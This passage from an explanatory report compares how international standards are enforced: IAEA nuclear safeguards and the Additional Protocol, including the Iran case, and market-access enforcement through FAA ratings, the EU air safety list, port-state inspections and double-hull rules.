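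This defence does not answer the complaint about unequal burdens. Industrial states without nuclear weapons feared that inspectors would learn commercial secrets or interrupt production, while competitors in the nuclear-weapon states avoided both. The nuclear-weapon states made voluntary offers to accept inspections partly in response. Carlson and colleagues say that these offers gave the IAEA experience at comparable plants and let the nuclear-weapon states appreciate, "at least to a limited extent", the burdens that inspection placed on others. But the burdens were still unequal, because the nuclear-weapon states could withdraw from inspection whenever they liked.

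Developing countries objected more broadly to safeguards, which they saw as an attempt by the great powers to limit their access to nuclear technology, according to *Inspectors for Peace*, the Arms Control Association's review of Roehrlich's later book on the agency. Some called the system a new form of colonialism. At the treaty's 1980 review conference, they complained that the promised transfer of technology had been inadequate, while developed states stressed strict safeguards. The conference ended without a resolution.

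Most states still accepted the unequal terms. After ratifications in 1975 and 1976, the treaty's safeguards extended to Japan and to West Germany's partners in Euratom, the European nuclear community. Inspections rose from 172 in 1970 to 2,050 in 1986. By 30 June 2025, the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states.

### How inspectors account for plutonium

The agency's basic method resembles a shop's stocktaking. The operator divides a plant into "material balance areas" and measures everything that enters or leaves each one. At intervals, usually about once a year, it also measures everything inside. The state reports the figures, and inspectors audit the records and check a sample of the material themselves. They then calculate:

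**Unaccounted material = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock**

Suppose a small plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships out 50 kg. Its books should show 110 kg at the end. If the operator measures only 107 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for.

The IAEA compares such a gap with the "significant quantity", the amount of material from which it cannot rule out that one nuclear weapon could be made. For plutonium this is 8 kg, which allows for losses during manufacture. A gap of 3 kg is well below that. If the closing measurement had been 101 kg, the gap would have been 9 kg, and inspectors would have had to find out why.

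A gap between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material can appear without any diversion, because plutonium can stick to pipes, a clerk can enter a wrong figure, and no instrument is exact. Errors in the other direction can hide a loss, so a small gap doesn't prove that nothing is missing.

Measurement error is manageable in a small plant but grows with the amount of material. Take a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and suppose that its annual balance has a typical error of 1 percent of that amount. The error is then:

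**8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg, or ten significant quantities**

An inspector who raised an alarm whenever more than 8 kg seemed to be missing would accuse an honest operator in about 46 years out of 100, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80 kg. To cut false alarms to 5 percent, the inspector would have to ignore any gap below about 132 kg. The inspector would then have about a 6 percent chance of noticing a real diversion of 8 kg, hardly better than the false-alarm rate. For a 95 percent chance of detection, about 263 kg would have to go missing, or some 33 significant quantities.

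Better measurement helps, but not enough to detect diversion reliably. If the plant measured its plutonium in 100 equal batches, each with an independent random error of 1 percent, the errors would partly cancel and the total error would fall to about 8 kg. The inspector would still notice an 8 kg diversion only about a quarter of the time. Errors from a badly calibrated instrument do not cancel at all, because they are the same in every batch.

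The IAEA recognised this problem and, according to Carlson and colleagues, worked with several governments on special guidelines for reprocessing plants so large that accounting could not detect the loss of one significant quantity over a year. Inspectors supplement the accounts with cameras and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. The cameras and seals can reveal an unexplained movement of plutonium even when the annual balance cannot.

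Inspectors also need to find a diversion before the state can turn the material into a weapon. The agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of plutonium within a month if it has been separated, and within three months if it is still in spent fuel. Grumm admits that such targets were a compromise between what governments wanted and what inspectors could achieve.

### Outside the treaty, out of sight, or on the way out

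Even perfect accounts cover only material within an agreement. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium that was not under IAEA safeguards. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied. In response, suppliers made sure that later item-specific agreements expressly ruled out nuclear explosives, including those that a government called peaceful. India, Israel and Pakistan are still outside the treaty. For 2024 the IAEA could conclude only that the items under safeguards in those countries had remained in peaceful use, and this finding did not cover the rest of their nuclear programmes.

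Some parties to the treaty have also been slow to meet their duty. At the end of 2024, three states without nuclear weapons still had no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026, according to a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Other states have so little nuclear material that the IAEA agreed to suspend most inspection procedures for them. It revised the terms of that arrangement in 2005, and now says it can no longer draw conclusions about states that have kept the original version.

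A more serious weakness is that accounting starts from what a state declares. The accounts can balance perfectly at every declared plant while a secret programme runs elsewhere. In the 1970s the IAEA thought its inspectors had no practical way to find such a programme, and that governments would not accept international police searching their territory. Iraq's undeclared programme, which came to light in 1991, forced governments to reconsider.

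Inspectors can also lose track of material that a state has declared. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three sites on 22 June, according to the IAEA (2026). Iran has since refused inspectors access to the bombed sites, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. It has also kept inspectors out of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

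Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, according to another EEAS statement. At 60 percent, that contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for weapons. This is more than ten times the significant quantity for highly enriched uranium, which is 25 kg of uranium-235. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog says it has been unable to inspect Iranian facilities* (2026) quotes the IAEA as saying it "cannot provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. This does not show that Iran has diverted any of it, but inspectors cannot apply the formula for unaccounted material without a closing measurement.

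Iran's duty to admit inspectors is binding, but only other governments can enforce it. On 9 September 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a resolution in favour of referring the matter to the Security Council, as 刁 and 沙达提 (2026) report in *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》*, from China's state news agency. Iran called the resolution a political tool. In November its Assembly of Experts, a senior clerical body, urged the authorities to consider leaving the treaty, and members of parliament also debated leaving, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

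Iran could lawfully leave the treaty under Article X, which allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A comprehensive safeguards agreement normally lasts only as long as the state remains in the treaty, so the inspectors' rights under it would end too. North Korea gave the IAEA a flawed account of its nuclear material in 1992, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

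In 2008 the United States and South Korea proposed a remedy that again relied on suppliers. If a country withdrew from the treaty, all states would stop nuclear cooperation with it, and it would have to eliminate the nuclear items it had acquired as a member or return them to the sellers. The treaty still contains no such rule.

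## The Additional Protocol: a stronger inspection standard that is still optional

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and IAEA inspectors were visiting its declared nuclear sites while its scientists secretly worked on a bomb. The inspectors uncovered the programme only in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council had given them far wider access than any safeguards agreement did. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) reports that some of the secret work took place in buildings next to ones under inspection.

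They blame the agreement more than the inspectors. The agreement essentially limited inspectors to certain points in declared facilities and gave the IAEA little information about the rest of the country.

Governments had discussed stronger safeguards at a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in 1990 but never formally adopted the recommendations they drafted. In *Proactive or Reactive*, Mayhew thinks they might have agreed on some measures even without the Iraq case, but that it made the weaknesses impossible to ignore. North Korea added to the pressure when samples showed that it had separated undeclared plutonium.

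### Which remedies needed new consent

The IAEA began with what its existing agreements allowed. In February 1992 its board reaffirmed the right to special inspections and required states to submit the design of a new plant as soon as they decide to build it. Previously, the design was normally due at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived, by which time the building might be almost finished. A year later the board endorsed a voluntary scheme for reporting trade in nuclear material and sensitive equipment.

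In December 1993 the agency started a two-year study, Programme 93+2, which sorted further remedies into two parts. The agency thought it already had the legal authority for Part 1 but would need new authority from states for Part 2. Environmental sampling, which means testing dust for traces of nuclear material, was in both parts. Inspectors could already take samples in places they had a right to enter, but needed new consent to take them elsewhere.

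In June 1995 the board took note of the plan to apply Part 1. Part 2 became the draft of a new agreement, which a special committee negotiated between July 1996 and April 1997. The board approved the result, the Model Additional Protocol, on 15 May 1997.

Like the earlier model safeguards agreement, the Additional Protocol binds a state only once that state has brought its own version into force, but no treaty requires states to adopt the Protocol. Some governments had pushed for a compulsory text. According to Mayhew, those who insisted on a voluntary one wanted to make sure it passed and had no political objection to its contents. The nuclear-weapon states also had to make concessions. The United States accepted all the measures, while China and Russia accepted only those relevant to their dealings with states without nuclear weapons. Rosenthal and colleagues believe the model protocol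 would have failed without these concessions.

### What inspectors gain

| | Comprehensive agreement alone | With an Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| **What the state reports** | Nuclear material, and the design of facilities that handle it | Also uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, manufacture and export of key equipment, and plans for the next ten years |
| **Where inspectors can go** | Agreed points in declared facilities, except in a special inspection | Any building on a nuclear site, and other places if the agency has a question or finds an inconsistency |
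| **Notice for access** | Usually between 24 hours and a week | 24 hours, or two hours for another building on a site that inspectors are already visiting |
| **Environmental samples** | Where inspectors already have access | Also at other locations |
| **Widest conclusion the IAEA can normally draw** | Declared material stayed in peaceful use | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |

To take an environmental sample, an inspector wipes a surface with a cloth and sends the cloth to a laboratory, which looks for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. The mix of isotopes shows what kind of work produced them. If a plant has declared that it enriches uranium to 5 percent, for instance, particles enriched to 60 percent need explaining. Removing every particle from a building is difficult, so samples can reveal work that ended years earlier.

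The negotiators limited the burden on states by requiring less of them. The IAEA had proposed that states report imports and exports of sensitive equipment, and that inspectors verify the reports. The protocol requires states to report only exports, and the agency does not check the reports systematically. Neither of the protocol's equipment lists includes "dual-use" items, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. A state can also restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets, provided the inspectors can still answer the question they came to resolve.

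After a state joins, the IAEA must evaluate everything it knows about the state and find no sign of undeclared material or activities before it can draw the "broader conclusion". By June 2026 it had done so for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others with a protocol in force, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). States can also lose this conclusion. The IAEA could not draw it for Ukraine because the war prevented inspectors from verifying some of the country's material.

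When a state earns the broader conclusion, the agency has reason to think it has no hidden plants and can usually relax some routine checks on less sensitive material. The agency now estimates how long each route to weapons material would take a state, and concentrates on routes of two years or less and on the most sensitive materials. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that the agency had applied a refined version of this method to 45 states. For almost all of them, the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell.

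### Who has joined

As of 30 June 2025, 138 states with comprehensive agreements also had Additional Protocols in force, up from 85 states in March 2009. Guinea and Somalia joined them in 2026, and the Japanese diplomat Shimizu put the total at 140 that June in *IAEA6月理事会*. This is about three quarters of the states with comprehensive agreements.

But the total is a poor guide to whether the protocol is in force in the countries where it would matter most. In 2009 Rosenthal and colleagues counted six treaty members without nuclear weapons that had more than one nuclear facility but no protocol in force: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. By mid-2026 only Mexico had brought one into force. Many of the countries that joined the protocol more recently, such as Somalia, have little or no nuclear material to inspect.

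Brazil's objection is partly about fairness. Its 2008 defence strategy ruled out further restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. Brazil also wants to protect the design of its enrichment centrifuges, and it is developing a nuclear-powered submarine. Argentina runs a joint inspection agency with Brazil, and the two have been reluctant to move separately. Egypt has long refused to take on new duties while Israel stays outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

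Syria shows what the IAEA can miss without an Additional Protocol. In *Syria*, a statement to the agency's board, the British diplomat Farrey (2026) said the Assad regime is now known to have built an undeclared reactor. Some questions had been open for fifteen years, and Syria cooperated fully only after the regime fell. In September 2026 Britain still hoped the new government would sign a protocol.

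### Attempts to make it obligatory

Some governments have tried to make the protocol compulsory through the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Article III requires safeguards but does not name a model agreement, so the parties could in principle agree that it now means a comprehensive agreement plus a protocol. But the treaty's review conferences work by consensus, and many non-aligned states insist on separating legal duties from voluntary measures. The 2010 conference only encouraged states to conclude protocols. In June 2026 the European Union called the two agreements together "the current verification standard under the NPT", but this is a statement of EU policy and does not bind states that have refused a protocol.

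Supplier countries have made more progress towards requiring the protocol. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that only states that had signed it should be able to import equipment for civilian nuclear programmes. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments coordinate their export rules, made a protocol a condition only for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce weapons material. Its guidelines accept a regional inspection arrangement in the meantime, a description that fits Argentina and Brazil. Both belong to the group, which decides by consensus. The guidelines are also non-binding, and each government applies them through its own export licences.

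The United States has also bargained with individual buyers. Under a 2009 agreement, the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing and had to bring a protocol into force, which it did in 2010, before American companies could get export licences. Saudi Arabia resisted similar terms through years of talks. India promised a protocol as part of the deal that reopened nuclear trade with it in 2008, but its version requires little more than reporting exports. As with the original safeguards, sellers' conditions work best when the buyer has few other suppliers to turn to.

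### Small quantities: changing the standard text

The IAEA closed another gap by rewriting the small quantities protocol, which suspends most inspection procedures for states with very little nuclear material. The original version also suspended a state's duty to send an initial report on its material and the agency's right to carry out checks, so the IAEA had to take the state's word that it qualified. Mayhew describes the reform as an initiative by the agency's staff to prevent a problem, unlike the Additional Protocol, which was a reaction to one.

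In September 2005 the board approved a new text that restored both the report and the right to check. It also withdrew the option from any state with an existing or planned nuclear facility. New applicants could get only the revised version. States that already had the old version kept it until each agreed to the change in an exchange of letters with the IAEA.

Twenty years later, 86 states had the new text and 13 still had the old one, according to the IAEA. In the year to June 2025, five states switched, and Saudi Arabia gave up its small quantities protocol, which brought the full inspection rules into effect there. The remaining 13 could keep the old text by doing nothing, whereas under shipping's tacit acceptance procedure they would have had to object in time to avoid the change.

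The revision was also easier to accept than the Additional Protocol. Most of these governments had almost nothing to report, so they gave up little by agreeing.

### Iran: provisional promises and binding ones

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003 but never ratified it, although the Security Council called on it to do so. It applied the protocol provisionally until February 2006, and again from January 2016 under a deal that limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left that deal in 2018. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, and inspectors have had no access under it since.

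In 2020, while the protocol applied, Iran refused inspectors entry to two places they had specified. The IAEA announced that its board had voted 25 to 2, with 7 abstentions, to call on Iran to cooperate. Iran let the inspectors in later that year, and their samples contained traces of uranium. On 12 June 2025, the board found that Iran had breached its binding safeguards agreement by failing to explain nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites.

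In February 2021, Iran also stopped following a binding rule, the 1992 requirement to report new plants as soon as it decides to build them. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) maintains that Iran is legally obliged to follow it. Iran is the only state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement and significant nuclear activities that does not follow the requirement.

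On the day of the board's finding, Iran told the agency about its new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. On 2 July 2025 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, which replied that no state can suspend a safeguards agreement. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. Iran cancelled that agreement on 20 November, the day the board adopted another resolution on Iran's nuclear programme.

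The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped its remaining inspections there. It has since returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power station, most recently from 12 to 15 September. It has not returned to the ten other declared facilities that, like Bushehr, were not bombed in 2025.

Iran wrote to the agency in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In November it said talks on monitoring could not proceed while the United States was threatening to strike its nuclear facilities, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. It also raised confidentiality concerns after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on its programme. A government that expects another attack has an obvious reason not to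 reveal where its uranium is, but a weaker reason to refuse to discuss the Isfahan plant's design at an office in Tehran, which the agency had offered as an alternative to a site visit.

The IAEA's Statute requires the agency's board to report a finding of non-compliance to the Security Council, but the board waited fifteen months to report Iran's. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) explains that members repeatedly deferred the report to give Iran time to cooperate. They voted for it on 9 September 2026, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions. China and Russia voted against. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), new sanctions are unlikely because both countries can veto them.

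Because the safeguards agreement is binding, the board had legal grounds to report Iran for refusing inspections. It could not have reported Iran merely for ceasing to apply the Additional Protocol, which Iran never ratified. Despite the agreement and the report, inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites.

The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium, but inspectors have not verified Iran's since June 2025. According to Reuters, the agency wrote in its latest report, dated 13 November 2026, that it did not know where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. It asked Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) reports that Iran repeated its commitment to resume safeguards once "legal and actual conditions"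 allow, but that its foreign ministry spokesman told reporters two days later not to expect better cooperation while the present situation lasts.

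## How ports, airspace and markets enforce a standard

Aircraft and ships travel to other countries to earn money, and those countries can refuse to let them in. A government with a valuable market can therefore set a condition of entry and leave foreign companies to decide whether the business is worth the cost of meeting it. If most decide it is, the standard spreads even to companies whose own governments have not adopted it or do not enforce it. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, need a government's permission to reach the material they want to check.

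In aviation and shipping, the country that receives the flight or cargo has the leverage, whereas in nuclear trade the suppliers had it. The United States has used this leverage to make foreign regulators apply ICAO Standards that their governments had already accepted, and to impose a tanker design that IMO had not yet required.

### The United States starts grading foreign regulators

On 25 January 1990 a Boeing 707 of the Colombian airline Avianca ran out of fuel while waiting to land in New York and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people on board. American investigators mainly blamed the crew, who had managed the fuel badly and never plainly told controllers they had an emergency. But the crash also drew attention to how little American officials knew about other countries' supervision of their airlines that flew to the United States.

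The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, began working on a method in mid-1991 and announced it in August 1992. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* explains the method's legal basis. Under Article 6 of the Chicago Convention, no scheduled airline may fly into a country without that country's permission. US air transport agreements usually add a right to restrict an airline whose government does not maintain the agreed safety standards.

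An FAA team typically spends a week with the foreign regulator. It uses a checklist built on the same eight critical elements as ICAO's audits, but covers only pilots' licences, aircraft operations and airworthiness. The FAA then puts the country, not the individual airline, in one of two categories:

- **Category 1.** The country meets ICAO's standards on all eight elements. Its airlines can apply to start flights to the United States or to "codeshare", which means selling seats on a partner's flights under their own flight numbers.
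- **Category 2.** The country fails on at least one element. Its airlines may keep their existing American services at the current level but cannot add any.

The early version of the FAA's rating system, described in *Public Disclosure of the Results of Foreign Civil Aviation Authority Assessments* (1994), was harsher because the lowest of its three categories barred a country's airlines from flying to the United States at all. The FAA had by then assessed more than 30 regulators and found two thirds of them deficient in some way. It decided to publish the ratings so that travellers could make informed choices.

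ICAO's voluntary assessments began two years later. American pressure probably made them easier to accept, because a government that expected the United States to assess its regulator had some reason to prefer assessment by an organisation in which it had a vote.

### The European list

The European Union has banned unsafe airlines through a common list since 2006. According to the European Commission's *EU Air Safety List*, a listed airline may not fly to, from or over EU territory, or may do so only under restrictions. If a country's regulator cannot meet its international duties, the Commission can ban every airline the country certifies, including those the list does not name. The Commission also lists airlines that do not fly to Europe, to warn Europeans travelling elsewhere.

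The EU had 154 airlines on its banned list after an update in June 2026, according to Le360's *Air Express Algeria banned from European airspace over safety concerns* (2026). Of these, 126 were from 16 countries whose regulators the EU considered inadequate. The same update removed Kyrgyzstan, whose airlines had been on the list since it began. ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026) reports that the Kyrgyz regulator had recently suspended the certificates of five airlines, leaving seven, to help get the ban lifted.

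The list may also discourage passengers. In a survey described in the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026), only 8 percent of Europeans said they would go ahead with a booking on a listed airline. But only 12 percent said they check the list before flying, so the ban itself probably matters more than travellers' choices. A banned airline can still lawfully sell seats to Europe by hiring aircraft and crews from an airline that the EU allows.

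### Thailand, 2015 to 2025

ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015 and found serious faults in the way its regulator certified airlines. On 20 March it designated them a significant safety concern, its category for immediate danger. It told governments but not the public, according to The Jakarta Post's *Thai airlines face scrutiny over safety bans new flights* (2015).

Other countries acted on the warning within days. Japan, South Korea and China refused new routes and charters by Thai airlines but let existing services continue. *China, Japan, S.Korea halt Thai air route expansion on safety concerns* (Jittapong and Dhanananphorn, 2015) reported that by 30 March airlines had cancelled about 100 charter flights to Japan and refunded or changed some 30,000 tickets. Thailand's transport minister called it "a domino effect" and hoped to resolve the problem within eight months.

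New airlines suffered most because the restrictions kept each airline to its existing routes. NokScoot had not yet begun scheduled flights and shelved its plans for Japan and South Korea, according to CAPA's *NokScoot and Thai AirAsia X set back by new ICAO-driven restrictions* (2015). Thai AirAsia X already flew to both countries but had to drop plans for a third Japanese destination.

It took Thailand ten years to recover both ratings:

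- **18 June 2015.** ICAO put a red flag beside Thailand's name on its public website. The regulator had missed a deadline for correcting the faults, according to The National's *Thai airlines to boost flights after removal of safety concerns*.
- **October 2015.** Thailand handed supervision to a new body, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT).
- **1 December 2015.** The FAA lowered Thailand to Category 2. The reasons included a shortage of technical officers, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025).
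- **6 October 2017.** ICAO removed the red flag after checking Thailand's work on 33 findings. CAAT's *Thailand red flag lifted* (2017) reports that 11 airlines had by then earned new certificates, and that experts from Britain, France, Japan and the EU had helped.
- **22 April 2025.** The FAA restored Category 1. A reassessment that began in November 2024 had produced 36 findings, which Thailand corrected by March, according to CAAT's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025).

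Thailand cleared ICAO's red flag in a little over two years but needed more than nine to regain the American rating. Commercial stakes may explain part of the difference. Thai airlines most wanted to grow in Japan, South Korea and China, and shares in Thai Airways rose nearly 8 percent when the red flag was lifted, then lost some of the gain. Thai Airways had ended its last American route weeks before the FAA's downgrade (ch-aviation, *US FAA downgrades Thailand to Category 2*, 2015), so the downgrade did Thai airlines little harm at first, although it prevented them from returning. The pandemic also disrupted these years, so the comparison is only suggestive.

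Later commercial gains are easy to overstate. United Airlines left Bangkok before ICAO or the FAA acted, and Category 2 never stopped American airlines from flying to Thailand. When United resumed flights in October 2025, more than 11 years after leaving, CAAT (2025) presented this as a sign of renewed confidence.

### Port inspections and "no more favourable treatment"

A shipowner can easily avoid a strict port if there is a lax one nearby. In 1982 fourteen European countries agreed to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, or Paris MoU, which is also the name of the organisation that runs it. The Paris MoU (2026) describes the memorandum as a voluntary agreement and counts 27 members today. Russia's membership has been suspended since May 2022. In 1995 an EU directive turned port inspections from a voluntary commitment into a legal duty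 for EU members. The safety rules that inspectors enforced were already in treaties.

Those treaties also cover ships from countries that have not joined them. SOLAS and MARPOL require their parties to give such ships "no more favourable treatment" than the ships of other parties. A country that has never joined MARPOL has no duty under the treaty to regulate its fleet, but when one of its tankers enters a French port, French inspectors apply MARPOL's requirements. Without this rule, an owner could escape a treaty by registering a ship in a country that had stayed out of it, and countries that wanted the registration fees would have a reason not to ratify.

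Inspectors rarely use their power to detain ships. The Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) reports that members carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and found faults in 9,879 of them, about 60 percent. They detained ships 688 times, in 4.18 percent of inspections, and banned 19 ships from the region's ports. Most ships with faults were only ordered to fix them. A detained ship, by contrast, earns nothing while its owner pays for repairs and port charges.

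Other regions have copied the arrangement. The largest counterpart, the Tokyo MoU, covers Asia and the Pacific. Its members inspected 19,980 of the roughly 30,000 ships operating there in 2025, according to World Ports' *Record number of inspections carried out by Tokyo MOU in 2025*.

### The white, grey and black lists

The Paris MoU also grades flag states by how often inspectors detain their ships. Every year it puts each flag with at least 30 inspections in the previous three years on a white, grey or black list. A simple ranking by detention rate would be unfair to small fleets, where one or two bad ships can change the rate a great deal. The Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026) therefore sets two limits that allow for chance:

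**Black limit = Np + 0.5 + z√(Np(1 − p))**

**White limit = Np − 0.5 − z√(Np(1 − p))**

N is the number of inspections, and p is the 7 percent detention rate that members chose as a yardstick. The square root measures how much the number of detentions would vary by chance, and z is set at 1.645, which corresponds to 95 percent confidence. The 0.5 adjusts for detentions coming in whole numbers.

For a flag with 1,000 inspections:

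1. The expected number of detentions is 1,000 × 0.07 = 70.
2. The variation due to luck is √(70 × 0.93) = √65.1, or about 8.07.
3. Multiplying by 1.645 gives a margin of about 13.3.
4. The black limit is 70 + 0.5 + 13.3 = 83.8, and the white limit is 70 − 0.5 − 13.3 = 56.2.

A flag with 84 or more detentions goes on the black list, and one with 56 or fewer goes on the white list. A flag in between goes on the grey list because its results do not clearly show whether it is better or worse than the yardstick.

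The formula is still in use. It produced the present lists, which are valid from 1 July 2026 to 6 July 2027, and the members plan to introduce a new method that month. Five flags illustrate how it works:

| Flag | Inspections, 2023 to 2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | White and black limits | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Denmark** | 1,163 | 15 | 1.3% | 67 and 96 | White |
| **Liberia** | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | 408 and 476 | White |
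| **Panama** | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | 369 and 433 | White |
| **Latvia** | 174 | 8 | 4.6% | 6 and 18 | Grey |
| **Cameroon** | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | 4 and 15 | Black |

Latvia has a lower detention rate than Panama but a worse grade, because its 174 inspections are too few to rule out good luck. Panama's place on the white list also depends on the formula's generous benchmark, a 7 percent detention rate. In recent years, inspectors detained ships in only about 4 percent of inspections. Panama's rate is higher than that, even though the Paris MoU describes white flags as "significantly better than average".

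The Paris MoU measures how far each black flag is from the yardstick by raising p in steps of three percentage points and repeating the calculation. p would have to reach about 25 percent for Cameroon's 44 detentions to fall within the limit.

A flag's grade affects the shipowners who register under it. Inspectors choose ships partly by risk profile, and ships in the lowest risk class face fewer inspections. A ship can be in that class only if its flag is on the white list and has shown evidence of an IMO audit. Owners who want fewer interruptions therefore have a reason to choose a well-run registry, which gives registries a commercial reason to accept an audit.

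### Double hulls

Port inspectors mostly enforce rules that governments have agreed at IMO. With double hulls, the United States acted first and IMO followed.

A double-hulled tanker has a second steel skin, separated from the cargo tanks by a gap, so that a minor grounding or collision may tear the outer skin without releasing oil. In the 1970s American negotiators asked IMO conferences to require a weaker version, a double bottom, but did not succeed. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 37,000 tonnes of crude oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of August 1990, which required double hulls on new tankers trading to the United States and set dates for retiring single-hulled ones, most by 2010.

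The United States was the world's largest oil importer, and a new tanker might work for 25 years. An owner who ordered a single-hull tanker in 1991 would have been buying a ship that could not serve its most important market. Other governments also had a reason to follow the American rule, since the old tankers that the United States turned away could end up in their waters.

In March 1992 IMO's members amended MARPOL to require a double hull, or an equally protective design, on large tankers ordered from July 1993. They also set age limits for existing single-hulled ships. The United States declined to be bound by the amendment because US law did not allow the alternative designs.

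European governments later used the same leverage to speed up the retirement of old tankers. After the *Erika* broke up off Brittany in December 1999, the European Commission proposed retiring single-hulled tankers earlier than MARPOL required. IMO agreed in April 2001 to phase out most of them by 2015. The *Prestige* sank off Spain in November 2002, and within a year the EU had barred single-hulled tankers carrying heavy oil from its ports and brought its own final phase-out date forward to 2010. IMO's members adopted much the same timetable in December 2003. They let flag states keep some ships in service until 2015 but let port states refuse those ships entry.

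IMO made double hulls mandatory without first recommending them. National or regional law already required them, and the prospect of different rules in different ports helped persuade governments that had resisted a global rule.

### Insurers and classification societies

Private companies also help enforce standards. Classification societies check a ship's hull and machinery against technical rules, and many flag states authorise them to carry out official surveys on the state's behalf. Insurers normally require a ship to keep its classification, and treaties on oil pollution require tanker owners to carry insurance. A tanker that loses its classification can therefore lose its insurance and, with it, access to most ports.

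Shipowners choose and pay the society that surveys their ships, and may prefer a lenient one. The Paris MoU tries to counter this by grading societies with the same formula it uses for flags, and counting those grades in the ships' risk profiles. In 2018 it linked 97 of 566 detentions to failings by the organisations that surveyed the ships, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published*. The Paris MoU's report for 2025 describes a "measurable decline" in the quality of certain societies, though not yet enough to change the overall grades.

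### Whose standard, and at whose expense

Market access gives the most influence to the governments with the largest markets. Thailand had no vote on its FAA rating, and Kyrgyzstan had none on the EU's list. In the FAA's defence, it tests for ICAO's standards and not its own regulations, as FAA (2015) stressed when it downgraded Thailand. Thailand had accepted those standards when it joined the Chicago Convention. That defence does not apply to double hulls, which Congress required before other governments had agreed to require them.

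Countries differ in their power to respond to enforcement, even when the standard is internationally agreed. After the FAA downgraded India's safety rating in 2014, Indian authorities imposed checks on US-registered aircraft, according to NBAA (2015), an American business aviation association. India regained its Category 1 rating in April 2015, though there is no evidence that the checks hastened this. A country that few American aircraft visit has no comparable response.

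Poor countries also find it harder to meet the standard. Their governments have less money for inspectors, and a ban reduces the income of the airlines that might help pay for them. A ban can also hurt safe airlines. The National reported that Thai Airways, Bangkok Airways, Thai Lion and NokScoot had all passed the industry's own safety audit, yet ICAO's red flag applied to the whole country. A receiving government can reply that an airline's certificate is only as reliable as the regulator that issued it, and that its first duty is to its own passengers. This is a good reason for a ban, but it doesn't justify offering nothing else. Thailand had foreign experts to help it, a large tourist industry and a new regulator. Kyrgyzstan spent twenty years on the European list, so exclusion alone does not quickly produce a competent authority.

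A government may also use safety as a pretext to protect its own companies. Even an honest rating can protect them, because Category 2 stops a foreign airline from adding flights to the United States while its American competitors can still add theirs. Three quarters of Europeans in the Commission's survey trusted the EU to keep politics and economic interests out of its list, but these respondents were not from the airlines it excludes. The Paris MoU protects better against favouritism, since anyone can check its calculations. Its members Latvia and Lithuania are on the grey list, while Panama and Liberia, which compete with European registries for ships, are on the white one. But inspectors still judge which faults justify detention.

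### Ships that stay away

The threat of being barred from a port has little effect on a shipowner who does not need that port. Since late 2022 Western governments have barred their companies from insuring or carrying Russian oil sold above a set price. Some owners stopped carrying the oil. Others kept carrying it without Western insurers or ports and delivered it to buyers elsewhere. Their tankers, many of them old, are part of what is often called the shadow fleet, which also carries Iranian oil. Owners hide behind shell companies, rename ships, switch off tracking signals and transfer cargo at sea. The sanctions were meant to reduce Russia's income, but they also moved tankers out of reach of the safety system.

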